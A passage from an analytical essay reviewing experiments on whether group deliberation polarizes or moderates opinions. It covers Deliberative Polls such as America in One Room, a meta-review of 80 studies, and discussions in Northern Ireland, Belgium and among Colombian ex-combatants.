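Restrictive participants in mixed groups became much more permissive, moving from 4.33 to 6.12. Those in like-minded groups also became more permissive, by 0.67 points, though under Sunstein's law they should have become more restrictive. Permissive participants became slightly more permissive in like-minded groups and did not move in mixed groups. By the end of the day, 20 of the 86 restrictive participants had crossed the middle of the scale, 14 of them in mixed groups, and nobody had crossed it in the other direction.

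The control group makes the result for like-minded groups look weaker. Its restrictive members moved 0.49 points in the permissive direction without attending anything, and its permissive members moved 0.51 points in the restrictive direction. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked people for their strong answers, and some of those answers would have been milder on any second survey. Subtracting the control group's movement leaves a shift of about 1.3 points for restrictive people in mixed groups and only about 0.2 for those in like-minded groups. It also makes the permissive like-minded groups look more polarized than their raw scores suggest. So the restrictive groups did not polarize, but there is little evidence that talking among themselves made them much more moderate. They kept moving after they went home, reaching 6.15 three weeks later,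 but the researchers did not survey the control group at that point.

It is hard to tell why these people changed their views. The share of immigration questions that participants answered correctly rose from 43 to 63 percent, with similar gains in every kind of group. But restrictive participants who learned more did not change their opinions significantly more than those who learned less, so the facts in the briefing probably did not cause the shift. They may have heard considerations they had previously left out. They may also have found some of their reasons hard to say aloud to strangers who had just agreed to justify their views. Or they may have given answers they thought respectable, although the surveys were anonymous. The results also reflect selection, because more than half of the invited restrictive volunteers stayed at home, and they were more opposed to immigration than those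 who came.

In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) compared the people who became more extreme with those who became more moderate in the same experiment, and found no difference in their socioeconomic, cognitive or affective profiles. They also reject the common assumption that moderation is a good outcome of deliberation and polarization a suspicious one. That seems right, since a person who thinks harder about what she cares about may well find that she should hold a stronger opinion.

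All the immigration groups had rules and moderators, so the experiment could not show what difference these made. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, tested this in discussions about Finland's Swedish-speaking minority. They sorted 187 Finnish speakers into favourable and unfavourable camps, then randomly assigned people within each camp to discussions with or without deliberative norms. Only the groups without rules or a facilitator polarized.

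This is better evidence that the format matters than any comparison between Colorado and Turku, which differ in too many other ways. But the rules and facilitation were introduced together, so we can't separate their effects. Both Finnish experiments also used strangers who met for a few hours. Sunstein expects groups to polarize more when their members share an identity and feel some loyalty to each other, as members of a party or a congregation do.

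### Mixed groups in 21 Deliberative Polls

The largest body of evidence on mixed groups comes from *Deliberative Distortions*, which covers 21 Deliberative Polls held between 1994 and 2009, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group answered questions on several issues, and each pairing of a group and an issue counts as one case, for 2,601 in total. Fishkin and Luskin wrote it with two others, so they were testing their own format for the faults that critics attribute to deliberation.

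They put every policy attitude on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Homogenization is the fall in the standard deviation within a group, from s₁ before discussion to s₂ after it:

H = s₁ − s₂

H is 0.5 if a group goes from an even split between the two extremes to complete agreement, and −0.5 if it does the reverse. Polarization is the movement of the group's average, A, towards whichever extreme was nearer at the start:

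P = (A₂ − A₁) × S

Here S is +1 if the average began above 0.5 and −1 if it began below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 scores +0.1, as does one that moves from 0.4 to 0.3, while a group that moves from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.1 counts as having moderated, even though it ends up more extreme than it began.

If participants were mostly seeking approval and avoiding disagreement, H and P should both be well above zero, but neither was. The spread of opinion shrank in 59.5 percent of cases, but the average fall was only 0.013. In a group of twenty with a middling spread of opinion, the spread would fall by slightly more than that if two people at opposite ends each moved 0.1 towards the centre. Groups polarized in only 45.4 percent of cases, and the average P was −0.022, a slight move towards the middle.

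The researchers also checked whether groups moved towards the initial views of their more advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated and the better off. The groups did so slightly less than half the time on every measure.

Participants did change their answers, by an average of 0.203, or about four-fifths of a step on a five-point scale. Some of that must be random, because people answer any survey somewhat differently the second time. But random changes would almost entirely cancel out in groups of about 15, moving the group's average by roughly 0.05, whereas the averages actually moved by 0.092. So discussion changed many opinions, often in a common direction, and left people nearly as far apart as before. A standard deviation doesn't show whether the same people still disagree with each other afterwards. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measure that separately in *Beyond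 Polarization*.

*Deliberative Distortions* offers an explanation for the lack of a pattern. Some forces in ordinary life push opinions apart, such as partisan news and neighbourhoods where everyone votes the same way. Others, mainly inattention and ignorance, keep opinions bunched near the middle. Weighing the arguments carefully undoes some of the effects of both. If the two are about equally strong, informed discussion should narrow the spread of opinion about as often as it widens it.

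The explanation fits the data, but it also suits the people who run the polls, because it lets them treat a lack of convergence as a sign of good deliberation. Nobody can observe the attitudes that participants would hold after full consideration, so nobody can check whether a group moved towards them. Still, if the explanation is correct, ignorance hides about as much disagreement as partisanship creates, which weakens the hope that people who think more carefully will agree more.

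The 21 polls were not a random sample of issues or countries, and 17 of them took place in Britain, the United States or Australia. The measures cover only policy attitudes, so they cannot show whether anyone's values changed.

### Why asking for consensus produces it

Other formats do sometimes produce strong homogenization, and *Deliberative Distortions* gives three reasons. The most obvious is the group's task. When organisers ask a group to reach consensus, members know that agreement counts as success, so they tend to agree. Even a request for a joint decision gives people a reason to support whichever option is ahead. The pressure to agree may also keep members from weighing arguments, and so make polarization more likely.

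Public votes and shows of hands have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because everyone can see where the majority stands. Moderators in Deliberative Polls discourage participants from announcing which policy they prefer and encourage them to discuss what each policy would do and whether that would be good. This removes most of the information people would use for social comparison but leaves the arguments.

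Recruitment also matters, because a randomly drawn group will contain people with different opinions and so hear a wider range of arguments than a group of volunteers who share an interest in the subject.

All this is plausible, and it fits the Colorado experiment, in which like-minded groups tried to reach a joint answer. But the researchers did not compare formats directly, and they concede there is little systematic evidence on individual design features. They also point out that people who still disagree may compromise on a course of action, so agreeing on one need not mean that anyone's attitudes have converged.

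### Eighty studies and two meanings of polarization

The wider literature is split almost evenly on whether group discussion increases or reduces polarization. *Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 published studies, from short classroom exercises to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Of the 67 that found an effect, 29 reported an increase in polarization and 31 a reduction. The results varied greatly by kind of study.

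| Kind of study | Number | Polarization rose | Polarization fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups only | 11 | 63.6% | 27.3% |
| Mixed groups only | 42 | 26.2% | 54.8% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 23.9% | 52.2% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56.0% | 16.0% |
| Published in political science | 39 | 35.2% | 58.9% |
| Published in social psychology | 19 | 57.9% | 15.8% |

The rows for group composition and facilitation agree with the Finnish and British experiments, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the features tend to occur together in the same studies. Political scientists who study deliberation usually provide moderators, briefing papers and mixed groups, while psychologists tend to run brief discussions in small groups. Caluwaerts and colleagues also suspect that researchers find it easier to publish the results their field expects, which are depolarization in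 political science and a shift to extremes in psychology. And a tally like this gives a classroom exercise as much weight as a national poll.

The results also varied with what the studies measured. Of the studies that measured opinions and ideas, 41.5 percent found that discussion increased polarization and 34 percent found that it reduced polarization. Of those that measured feelings towards the other side, 25 percent found an increase and 54.2 percent found a reduction. People may come to like their opponents more without agreeing with them more.

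The studies of opinion use "polarization" to mean different things. In 27 of them, it meant a group gathering around one extreme, and in 19 it meant people moving apart towards opposite poles. Boulder's residents polarized in the first sense as they came to agree with one another, but the second sense applies only when they are compared with the residents of Colorado Springs.

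## America in One Room: a polarized electorate before and after discussion

In September 2019, just before the presidential primary season, James Fishkin's team brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend to see whether discussion would bring the views of Democrats and Republicans closer together. They called the event America in One Room. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants and a control group of 844 other voters.

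The weekend followed the usual format of a Deliberative Poll, with groups of about 13 discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants rated 47 policy proposals before and after the weekend, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Many of the proposals came from that year's presidential candidates.

### Which proposals counted as polarized

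*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on 26 proposals that split the parties especially sharply. Each had to meet two conditions before the weekend. At least 15 percent of each party had to give the most extreme answer, with Democrats at one end of the 0-to-10 scale and Republicans at the other. In each party, a majority of those who took a position also had to be on the same side as the party's extreme members. Repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, qualified easily, with 58 percent of Democrats answering 0 and 48 percent of Republicans answering 10.

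Depolarization meant that the average Democrat and the average Republican moved closer together, even if both moved in the same direction rather than towards the middle. The researchers also counted cases where the two averages ended up on the same side of 5, even if they were no closer. By that rule, a change from 7 and 4 to 10 and 6 would count as depolarization, although the gap had grown from 3 points to 4. The rule makes little difference to the Dallas results, where only one proposal depended on it to count as a significant change.

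### How far the parties moved

The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. The change was statistically significant on 20 of them when compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly moved. The table shows average ratings for a few of the proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
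| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Some of these changes are very large for one weekend. But averaged over all 26 proposals, the gap between the parties fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0, so more than three-quarters of it remained at the end. On 17 of the 26, the average Democrat and the average Republican were still on opposite sides of the midpoint.

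On 19 of the 26 proposals, the Republican and Democratic averages moved in the same direction rather than toward each other, and the gap usually narrowed because one party moved further. Republicans moved more on immigration, and Democrats moved more on the economy. This looks more like both parties learning the same thing about a proposal than like compromise, though it could also happen if everyone was responding to the mood of the event.

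On the 21 proposals that did not meet the criterion, the parties moved significantly closer on only five, partly because they started closer together. Fishkin and his co-authors had also expected deliberation to depolarize mainly where partisanship was strong, because people who have heard one side's arguments have the most to learn from the other's. They drew on the psychologist Ziva Kunda's finding that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments to others.

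Participants who began at 0 and those who began at 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals. This is weak evidence on its own, since someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down. It is more convincing because people in the control group who started at the extremes moved significantly less.

### What the questions asked about

All 26 items are proposals for government action, and people could change their opinion on most of them without changing their values. One proposal was to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Democratic support fell from 82 to 59 percent, and participants worried that a single national rate would not reflect local conditions. A person can come to doubt that $15 is the right rate for a poor rural county without caring any less about low-paid workers.

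One proposal would have given newborns a bond that grew until they turned 18, when they could spend it on education or "other essentials for a start in life". Democratic support for it fell from 62 to 21 percent between Thursday and Sunday. Democrats raised concerns about the cost of proposals like this one, given the national debt. Most of the plan's original supporters probably still cared about children's prospects, but had not thought about the cost when they first backed it.

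One foreign policy item, whether presidents should need explicit approval from Congress to send troops into combat, sounds more like a principle. Republicans moved from 4.11 to 5.38, and Democrats stayed near 8.6. But Donald Trump, a Republican, was president at the time, so some people may have answered with him in mind at first. They could have moved because they had started to think about presidents in general.

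The shift most likely to reflect a change in values was in Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they apply to live and work in the United States, which fell from 79 to 40 percent. The proposal raises questions about what people who have broken the law deserve, as well as about the policy's effects. All the participants were registered voters, so none were undocumented, but many had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and brought those people's experiences into the discussion. Fishkin and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards greater sympathy.

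In the weighted-sum model, greater sympathy could mean a larger weight on immigrants' welfare. But a Republican who already cared about families might have heard for the first time how the policy would affect them, which would change a belief or add a consideration without changing any weight. Policy ratings alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Feelings towards the other party

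Participants also rated each party on a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers mean warmer feelings. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6. Ratings in the control group barely changed. People still felt fairly cold towards the other side by Sunday, but these are big effects for experiments on partisan hostility.

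The people with the most extreme policy views warmed the most to the other party. Among Republicans who had given extreme answers on at least 16 of the 26 proposals, the average rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29, though there were only ten of them. Fishkin and his co-authors suggest that these people had had the least contact with the other side before the event. They explain the general warming by the contact hypothesis, that hostile groups come to like each other better when they meet as equals and cooperate on a shared task with institutional support. In Dallas, the shared task was to agree on questions for the experts.

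Warmer feelings are not agreement, but they could help people take in arguments they would otherwise dismiss.

### Ten months later

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the participants' averages.

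| Issue area | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants had kept a little over a quarter of their shift on immigration and roughly a sixth of their shifts on foreign policy and the economy. The change seemed to last only on health care. But the pandemic had begun by then and may have changed people's views on health care whether or not they had been to Dallas. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group over the whole ten months, the lasting effect on policy attitudes appeared to "wash out". The warmer feelings towards the other party had also largely faded, and the researchers attributed this to the election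 campaign.

These averages cover participants of all parties, so they don't directly show how wide the partisan gap was in July. But people in the broad middle of the liberal-conservative scale had moved toward its center over the weekend, and by July they had moved a good part of the way back.

Other effects lasted longer. Participants followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group did and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled the House and the Senate. This advantage appeared only after the weekend, so they must have learned this on their own.

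Their votes differed too. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Trump by 28.2 percentage points, while the control group preferred him by 3.8. The weekend does not explain that whole difference, because participants were more liberal than the control group from the start, by 0.33 points on the policy score, more than the 0.27 points they moved in Dallas. They were also more educated and less likely to be white. Fishkin and his co-authors used the control group to predict how people would vote given their backgrounds and opinions, and found that participants just left of centre supported Biden more often than predicted. But the researchers estimate that the policy shift over the weekend raised the average participant's chance of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points.

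Participants' policy scores also predicted their votes better than control group members' scores predicted theirs. Similarly, values had come to predict policy attitudes better in earlier Deliberative Polls.

### Does a considered judgment have to last?

Fishkin argues that the reversion matters little for the poll's purpose. The organisers want to know what a sample of the public thinks when the issues are fresh and people have engaged with the competing arguments. Those judgments can serve as a recommendation to government. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual company and sources of news. By the same reasoning, a jury's verdict still stands even if the jurors have forgotten the evidence a year later.

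This is a convincing defence of public consultation, but it gives less support to the claim that the Dallas results show values converging. If participants' opinions reverted because they forgot what they had learned, that learning probably caused the original change. Someone who had come to care more about refugees for their own sake would still care more after forgetting the briefing paper.

That argument isn't conclusive, because values may need reinforcement too. People who belong to a church or a union keep up their commitments partly by spending time with others who share them. A real change in values could therefore fade once a person went home, and it would then be unclear whether her answers on Sunday or those from the following July better represented what she cared about.

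Someone who believes that values would converge under idealized reflection can argue that participants reverted because they forgot the arguments, which doesn't refute a claim about what people would think with all the arguments in front of them. But this reply assumes that the weekend brought participants closer to full consideration than the next ten months did. During those months they also followed a campaign closely and lived through the start of a pandemic, and some may have reverted because they had second thoughts.

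Bringing the same people back and reminding them of the arguments could show whether they had forgotten those arguments or changed their minds. If they had only forgotten, most should return to their September answers. The follow-up surveys could not test this because they asked for opinions without repeating the discussion.

### Climate in 2021

The next edition was held online with an automated moderator. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes how 962 people discussed climate and energy in 104 small groups, with a control group of 661. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many questions, Republican support rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more. Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power plants. Most Republicans remained wary of phasing out oil and gas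 by 2050.

This study gives more evidence than the Dallas one about why people changed their views. The researchers asked how strongly participants agreed with four statements about climate change being a problem, and how worried they were about the state of the natural environment. Both measures rose, and agreement rose most among people who were initially most opposed to climate policies. Participants whose agreement and worry increased more also changed their policy views more. This is consistent with policy attitudes changing in response to beliefs about the problem, though people who had come to favour a policy might also have adjusted their beliefs to match. The increase in worry is ambiguous, since people may expect more damage or may mind the same damage more.

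The follow-up in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, looked at how climate affected people's votes. The importance people gave to climate had almost no bearing on which party they wanted to control Congress in the control group, but it mattered a lot among participants. Participants who called climate their most important issue were 10 percent more likely than similar people in the control group to want a Democratic Congress, and those who considered it unimportant were 23 percent less likely. The two groups did not differ on crime, which nobody had discussed at the event.

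If these estimates are right, participants' votes a year after deliberating together depended more on how much they cared about climate. That could widen the differences in voting between people with different priorities. But the researchers measured importance after the event, so deliberation itself may have affected who called climate important.

### Democratic reform in 2023

In June 2023, nearly 600 people met online to discuss 76 proposals on elections and democratic institutions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform*, 2023). In *Can We Deliberate, Please?*, the journalist James Traub describes one small group he sat in on. A conservative member said that votes were not safe, and a retired man who had studied politics cited research finding that fraud was rare. Neither side persuaded the other, but everyone stayed polite. Traub thought that, on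 most of the reforms, few participants had deep convictions to begin with.

The researchers surveyed participants and a control group again about three months later. *America in One Room*, the follow-up summary from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, gives these percentages for Republicans.

| Republicans who ... | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support restoring voting rights to people released from prison | 35 | 57 | 48 |
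| Support online voter registration | 30 | 48 | 38 |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility at the polls | 31 | 63 | 59 |
| Believe easier registration creates more opportunity for fraud | 57 | 41 | 49 |
| Favour "making sure everyone who wants to vote can do so" | 72 | 90 | 81 |

About half of the typical change lasted, as did nearly all of the change on party challenges. For the policy proposals in the summary, the remaining changes were significant compared with the control group. The changes lasted much better than those after Dallas, but the follow-up came after three months rather than ten, and these participants did not go home to a presidential campaign at its height. Many of the reforms were also technical and unfamiliar, so participants may have had no earlier opinion to return to. The summary covers only some of the 76 proposals, and changes on the others may have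 lasted less well.

Republicans' beliefs about fraud could have driven their opinions on policy. Their fear of fraud fell and then partly returned, while their support for online registration rose and then partly fell back. These shifts could have happened without any change in how much they valued secure elections.

Unlike the others, the last row of the table concerns a goal, which the lab calls "value-laden". Support for it rose in both parties. Among Democrats it went from 80 percent to 93 and was still at 93 three months later. This is some evidence that deliberation can strengthen support for a broad principle, and that the effect can last for months. The gap between the parties, however, shrank from 8 points to 3 over the weekend and then grew to 12. A change of a few points between surveys could easily be sampling error, but these figures give no sign of lasting convergence.

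The question also doesn't measure how people weigh one value against another. Almost anyone can favour letting everyone who wants to vote do so. Disagreement starts when a rule that makes voting easier might also make fraud easier, and people have to decide how much risk of fraud they would accept in exchange for easier voting.

### Pennsylvania in 2025 and a successor in 2026

In June 2025, 175 registered voters from Pennsylvania spent four days in Philadelphia discussing 65 proposals. Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* reports that Republican support for state-level protection of immigrants who had arrived as children rose from 18 to 38 percent. Democratic support for requiring voters to show identification rose from 48 to 57 percent. The share of participants who said they respected opposing political views rose from 72 to 91 percent,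 and the share willing to compromise with opponents rose from 80 to 90 percent.

Fishkin said that the participants "consistently depolarized", but on one of the headline results the parties moved further apart. Overall support for admitting more low-skilled workers doubled from 25 to 50 percent. It rose from 41 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 9 to 30 percent among Republicans, so the gap between them widened from 32 points to 39. All these figures come from surveys just before and just after the event, so they can't show whether the changes lasted.

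The series has also included young people. The Close Up Foundation (2024) and its partners surveyed 430 first-time voters before and after a similar event in 2024. In July 2026, the foundation hosted another 400 in Washington to discuss topics including artificial intelligence and immigration. The Hoover Institution, a partner, describes participants who came away with fewer stereotypes about their opponents, but these are personal impressions rather than measurements of opinion change.

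At the 2026 event, participants filled in a "Civic Profile", which asked where they stood on tensions between values, such as liberty against equality and tradition against change. They did this near the end of the four days, so their answers can't show whether discussion had changed their priorities. One participant said the profile had revealed underlying differences with friends whose views had seemed similar.

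## Northern Ireland, Belgium and Colombia: discussion in divided societies

People in Northern Ireland disagree mainly about which country it should belong to, while the Democrats and Republicans who met in Dallas disagreed about what their country should do. Unionists, most of them Protestant, want it to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, most of them Catholic, want it to join the Republic of Ireland. About 3,500 people died in the conflict that the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended.

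Discussion faces more obstacles in a divided society. As Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues point out in *Deliberating across Deep Divides* (2014), people on opposing sides may not trust each other or listen with an open mind. They may also see the other side's arguments as a cover for its interests. A good argument about school budgets will not persuade anyone who thinks the speaker has another motive.

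Identity also makes it harder to define agreement on values. A unionist and a nationalist may both care a great deal about living in a state that represents their own people. Described that way, they give the same value the same weight but want opposite things, and information about taxes or hospitals may not change that. In the weighted-sum model, they have to count as caring about two different things, a British state and an Irish one. So this dispute could continue even if reflection led everyone to the same general principles.

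### Parents in Omagh

The first Deliberative Poll in a deeply divided society took place in Omagh, Northern Ireland, on 27 January 2007, according to *Deliberative Polling® on Education Policy in Omagh, Northern Ireland*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Omagh is a market town where a bomb had killed 29 people in August 1998, four months after the peace agreement. Participants discussed the future of the local schools. Schools across Northern Ireland were largely separated by religion. Protestants made up 1 percent of pupils in Catholic schools, and Catholics made up 4.9 percent in the state schools that most Protestants attended, according to Participedia's *A Deliberative Poll on Education Policy in Northern Ireland* (2011).

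Interviewers surveyed 565 parents of school-age children at randomly chosen addresses. Of these, 250 said they were willing to attend the event, 127 came, and 121 completed the second questionnaire. Participants were 63 percent Catholic and 34 percent Protestant, close to the district's mix, but three-quarters were women. The event lasted one day, with small groups of about ten.

The figures below come from Newcastle University, Stanford University and Queen's University Belfast's *A Deliberative Poll on Education* (2018).

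| Percentage of parents who ... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Views of the other community** | | |
| Catholics: Protestants are open to reason | 33 | 56 |
| Protestants: Catholics are open to reason | 37 | 46 |
| Catholics: Protestants are trustworthy | 49 | 58 |
| Protestants: Catholics are trustworthy | 47 | 62 |
| **Practical cooperation** | | |
| Support schools sharing facilities | 68 | 79 |
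| Support partnerships with the closest schools | 60 | 72 |
| **Who runs the schools** | | |
| Support jointly managed schools | 58 | 53 |
| Support more integrated schools | 72 | 69 |

Trust rose on both sides, but liking did not rise much. The share of all parents who viewed Catholics favourably rose from 54 to 59 percent, and the share who viewed Protestants favourably rose from 54 to 55 percent. Parents seem to have learned that the other side would listen, which is useful when they have to negotiate.

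Support for practical cooperation may have grown because participants learned about a new rule that would require secondary schools to offer 14-year-olds at least 24 subjects. The share who knew this rose from 21 to 74 percent. A small school can hardly teach 24 subjects by itself, so a parent who learned about the rule had a reason to favour sharing a laboratory with a neighbouring school, whatever she thought about reconciliation.

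Support for changing who runs the schools did not grow. Fewer parents wanted to keep all the existing types of school (43 percent, down from 60), but support for the two mixed alternatives also fell, by three and five points, which could easily be chance among 121 people. Most parents had favoured more integrated schools before the weekend's discussion, so the discussion did not produce that agreement. Support for integrated schools also does not determine where parents send their children. In a later survey, reported in the Northern Ireland Department of Education's *Research report on demand for Integrated Education, Published*, 55 percent of adults said they would prefer an integrated school, but the main influences on school choice were quality, facilities, travel and distance.

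These results should be treated with some caution. Newcastle University, which led the research, describes comparing the second poll with the first but mentions no control group. The slides label only the knowledge figures as covering just the participants. If the other "before" figures include parents who did not attend, part of each change reflects who attended. Only about 41 Protestants completed the final questionnaire.

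### What the organisers left off the agenda

Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation that paid for the Omagh poll, wanted to find out how far parents would let their children share schooling with the other community. The parents did not discuss whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom. Schooling was a sensible topic because pupil numbers were falling, the government had to reorganise the schools anyway, and parents in both communities wanted a good education for their children.

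But the same features made agreement more likely. When organisers look for a topic on which both communities stand to gain, they select cases where people like Ann and Ben can agree despite their different priorities. The Omagh poll is good evidence that such topics exist in a divided town, but it can't show what would have happened with a harder topic.

In March 2019, a forum in Belfast took up the harder question of whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom. Its 49 members spent a day comparing that option with two versions of a united Ireland. Pow and Garry, in *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?*, compared the forum with a citizens' assembly on social care for older people, which had met a few months earlier. The assembly's 75 members met over two weekends.

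In each forum, more than nine in ten participants said that they could speak freely and that people treated each other's views with respect. Participants in the constitutional forum endorsed these statements more strongly, although Pow and Garry had expected that discussion to be less respectful. The difference between the forums came from participants who were neither unionist nor nationalist.

Opinions were another matter. On social care, 63 percent said that discussion had changed their views, while on the constitution 55 percent said it had not. None of the seven nationalists in the constitutional forum reported a change, and only a quarter of the unionists and of those who were neither did. (One paragraph of the article gives the figures for nationalists and for "neither" the other way round, but only this assignment adds up to the 63 percent.)

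This is the most direct evidence from Northern Ireland on the disputed question itself, and it suggests that people can discuss it politely without changing their minds. The evidence is limited, though, because participants reported their own changes in a single survey at the end, which can't show whether those who changed their views moved closer together. The constitutional forum also lasted one day, compared with two weekends for the other, and that might explain part of the difference regardless of the topic.

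People with strong constitutional identities may also be harder to recruit. Participants who were neither unionist nor nationalist made up 59 percent of the constitutional forum, compared with about half of the population. Ohio State University (2024) found that an online town hall on the Good Friday Agreement, which 270 people attended in 2023, also appealed particularly to people who identified with neither side.

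### Dutch and French speakers in Belgium

Belgium is divided between Dutch speakers and French speakers, who have separate parties and media and have argued for decades over how much the country should hold in common. Few people have died over this division, so it is milder than Northern Ireland's, but the main Belgian experiment dealt with a subject more central to the division than schooling was in Omagh.

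Didier Caluwaerts and Kris Deschouwer brought citizens together to discuss the future of relations between Belgium's language groups. Some discussion groups spoke only Dutch or only French, and others were mixed. The researchers also varied the rule each group used to make its decision, since a majority that can outvote everyone else has less reason to persuade them. They assessed how well people deliberated, for example whether they gave reasons and treated other speakers with respect.

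Pow and Garry report that the mixed-language groups deliberated better than the single-language groups, even though members of the single-language groups had less to fight about. Perhaps people explain themselves more carefully to listeners who don't share their assumptions, or are simply on their best behaviour. Either way, the contrast with groups of like-minded people is encouraging, since those groups can drift towards an extreme without hearing an objection.

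Caluwaerts and Reuchamps (2014), in *Does Inter-group Deliberation Foster Inter-group Appreciation?*, used data from two Belgian experiments to find out what made people think better of the other language group. The presence of members of that group mattered most, while the quality of the discussion had only a limited effect.

If meeting people produces most of the goodwill, the rise in trust after a day of discussion in Omagh is weak evidence that anyone found the other side's arguments convincing. A Dutch speaker in Belgium could come home from a mixed group thinking that French speakers are decent people and still want Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north, to run its own affairs. Findings about the quality of talk and about attitudes to the other group don't show whether discussion changes what people want politically.

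### Former fighters in Colombia

In 2008, researchers working with the political scientist Jürg Steiner organised 28 discussions in Bogotá among 342 former fighters, some from left-wing guerrilla groups such as the FARC and some from right-wing paramilitaries. These participants had more to forgive than those in Northern Ireland or Belgium, because the two sides had recently been shooting at each other.

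The researchers first tried to draw a random sample from the approximately 3,000 ex-combatants in a government reintegration programme in the Bogotá area. Many of those invited did not come, and some were too traumatised or violent to include safely. The researchers instead let people attend one discussion in place of their twice-monthly sessions with a tutor and keep their full stipend. The participants resembled the rest of the programme in age, sex and education, but unlike people still fighting, they had all left the war.

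Jaramillo (2013) reports in *Transformative Deliberative Moments Among Ex-Combatants In Colombia* that most of the ex-combatants still sympathized more with their former comrades than with the other side.

Participants in these discussions, unlike those in a Deliberative Poll, received no briefing papers, and the moderators did nothing to encourage good behaviour. The moderators asked for recommendations on how left and right, guerrillas and paramilitaries, could live together in peace, and then did not steer the discussion. The researchers wanted to see whether the participants would deliberate without help.

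Jaramillo and Steiner (2014), in *Deliberative Transformative Moments*, set out a way to measure that. They put every contribution, however short, into one of four categories:

- It keeps the discussion at a high level, because people stay on a relevant topic, respond to each other and listen with respect.
- It brings the discussion down, for example by going off topic or making no sense.
- It leaves the discussion at a low level.
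- It raises the discussion again by opening a relevant topic and giving reasons to discuss it.

The second and fourth categories are the "transformative moments". Coding depends on context, so even one word can be coded as keeping a discussion at a high level. One group was debating whether to execute, imprison or castrate rapists when a former paramilitary proposed helping them to change instead. A former guerrilla supplied the word "rehabilitation", and the discussion continued.

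To check the method, both researchers separately coded one whole discussion and agreed on 98 of its 107 contributions, or 92 percent. But most contributions leave the level of discussion unchanged, and a typical discussion has about ten turning points, so two coders could agree this often and still disagree about several of the turning points.

In the six discussions they analysed, Jaramillo and Steiner found 30 moments when the level of deliberation rose and 30 when it fell. Similar counts are expected, because a discussion that has fallen has to rise before it can fall again. The triggers are more informative than the counts. Personal stories, which some theorists of deliberation distrust, raised the level seven times and lowered it five times.

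In one of the upward cases, these former enemies found something in common. The discussion had drifted into vague remarks about social classes when Ernesto, a former paramilitary, described getting lost in a rich part of Bogotá with a cousin and a friend. Neighbours called the police, who told them to leave. Another former paramilitary then recalled residents of Cartagena who wanted ex-fighters out because they feared for their children. Arturo, a former guerrilla who had rambled earlier, then asked how all of them, rich and poor, guerrillas and paramilitaries, could help people live together in peace.

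Jaramillo and Steiner think the stories worked by letting both sides see that, as ex-combatants, they suffered the same discrimination. That is a basis for better relations, which is striking given their history. But the two sides could share a grievance against wealthy neighbours and the police without changing their minds about whether the guerrillas had been right to take up arms or how Colombia should divide its wealth.

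The question put to the groups made this easier. It was about how to live together, which it took as the goal, and it left aside who had been to blame and what they owed their victims. Participants were free to raise these matters, and would have been coded favourably for doing so well, but the coding measures whether a discussion flows, not whether the speakers agree. Jaramillo chose this standard deliberately. In her view, former enemies need to recognise that the other side also has good arguments, even if they never reach consensus, because this makes the other side seem more human and so might reduce the risk of violence.

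The University of Bern's *Deliberation* page offers English translations of the discussions, so readers can check some of the coding. The translations can show whether participants acknowledged each other's arguments that day, but not whether they trusted each other a year later.

### Could discussion make things worse, or change nothing?

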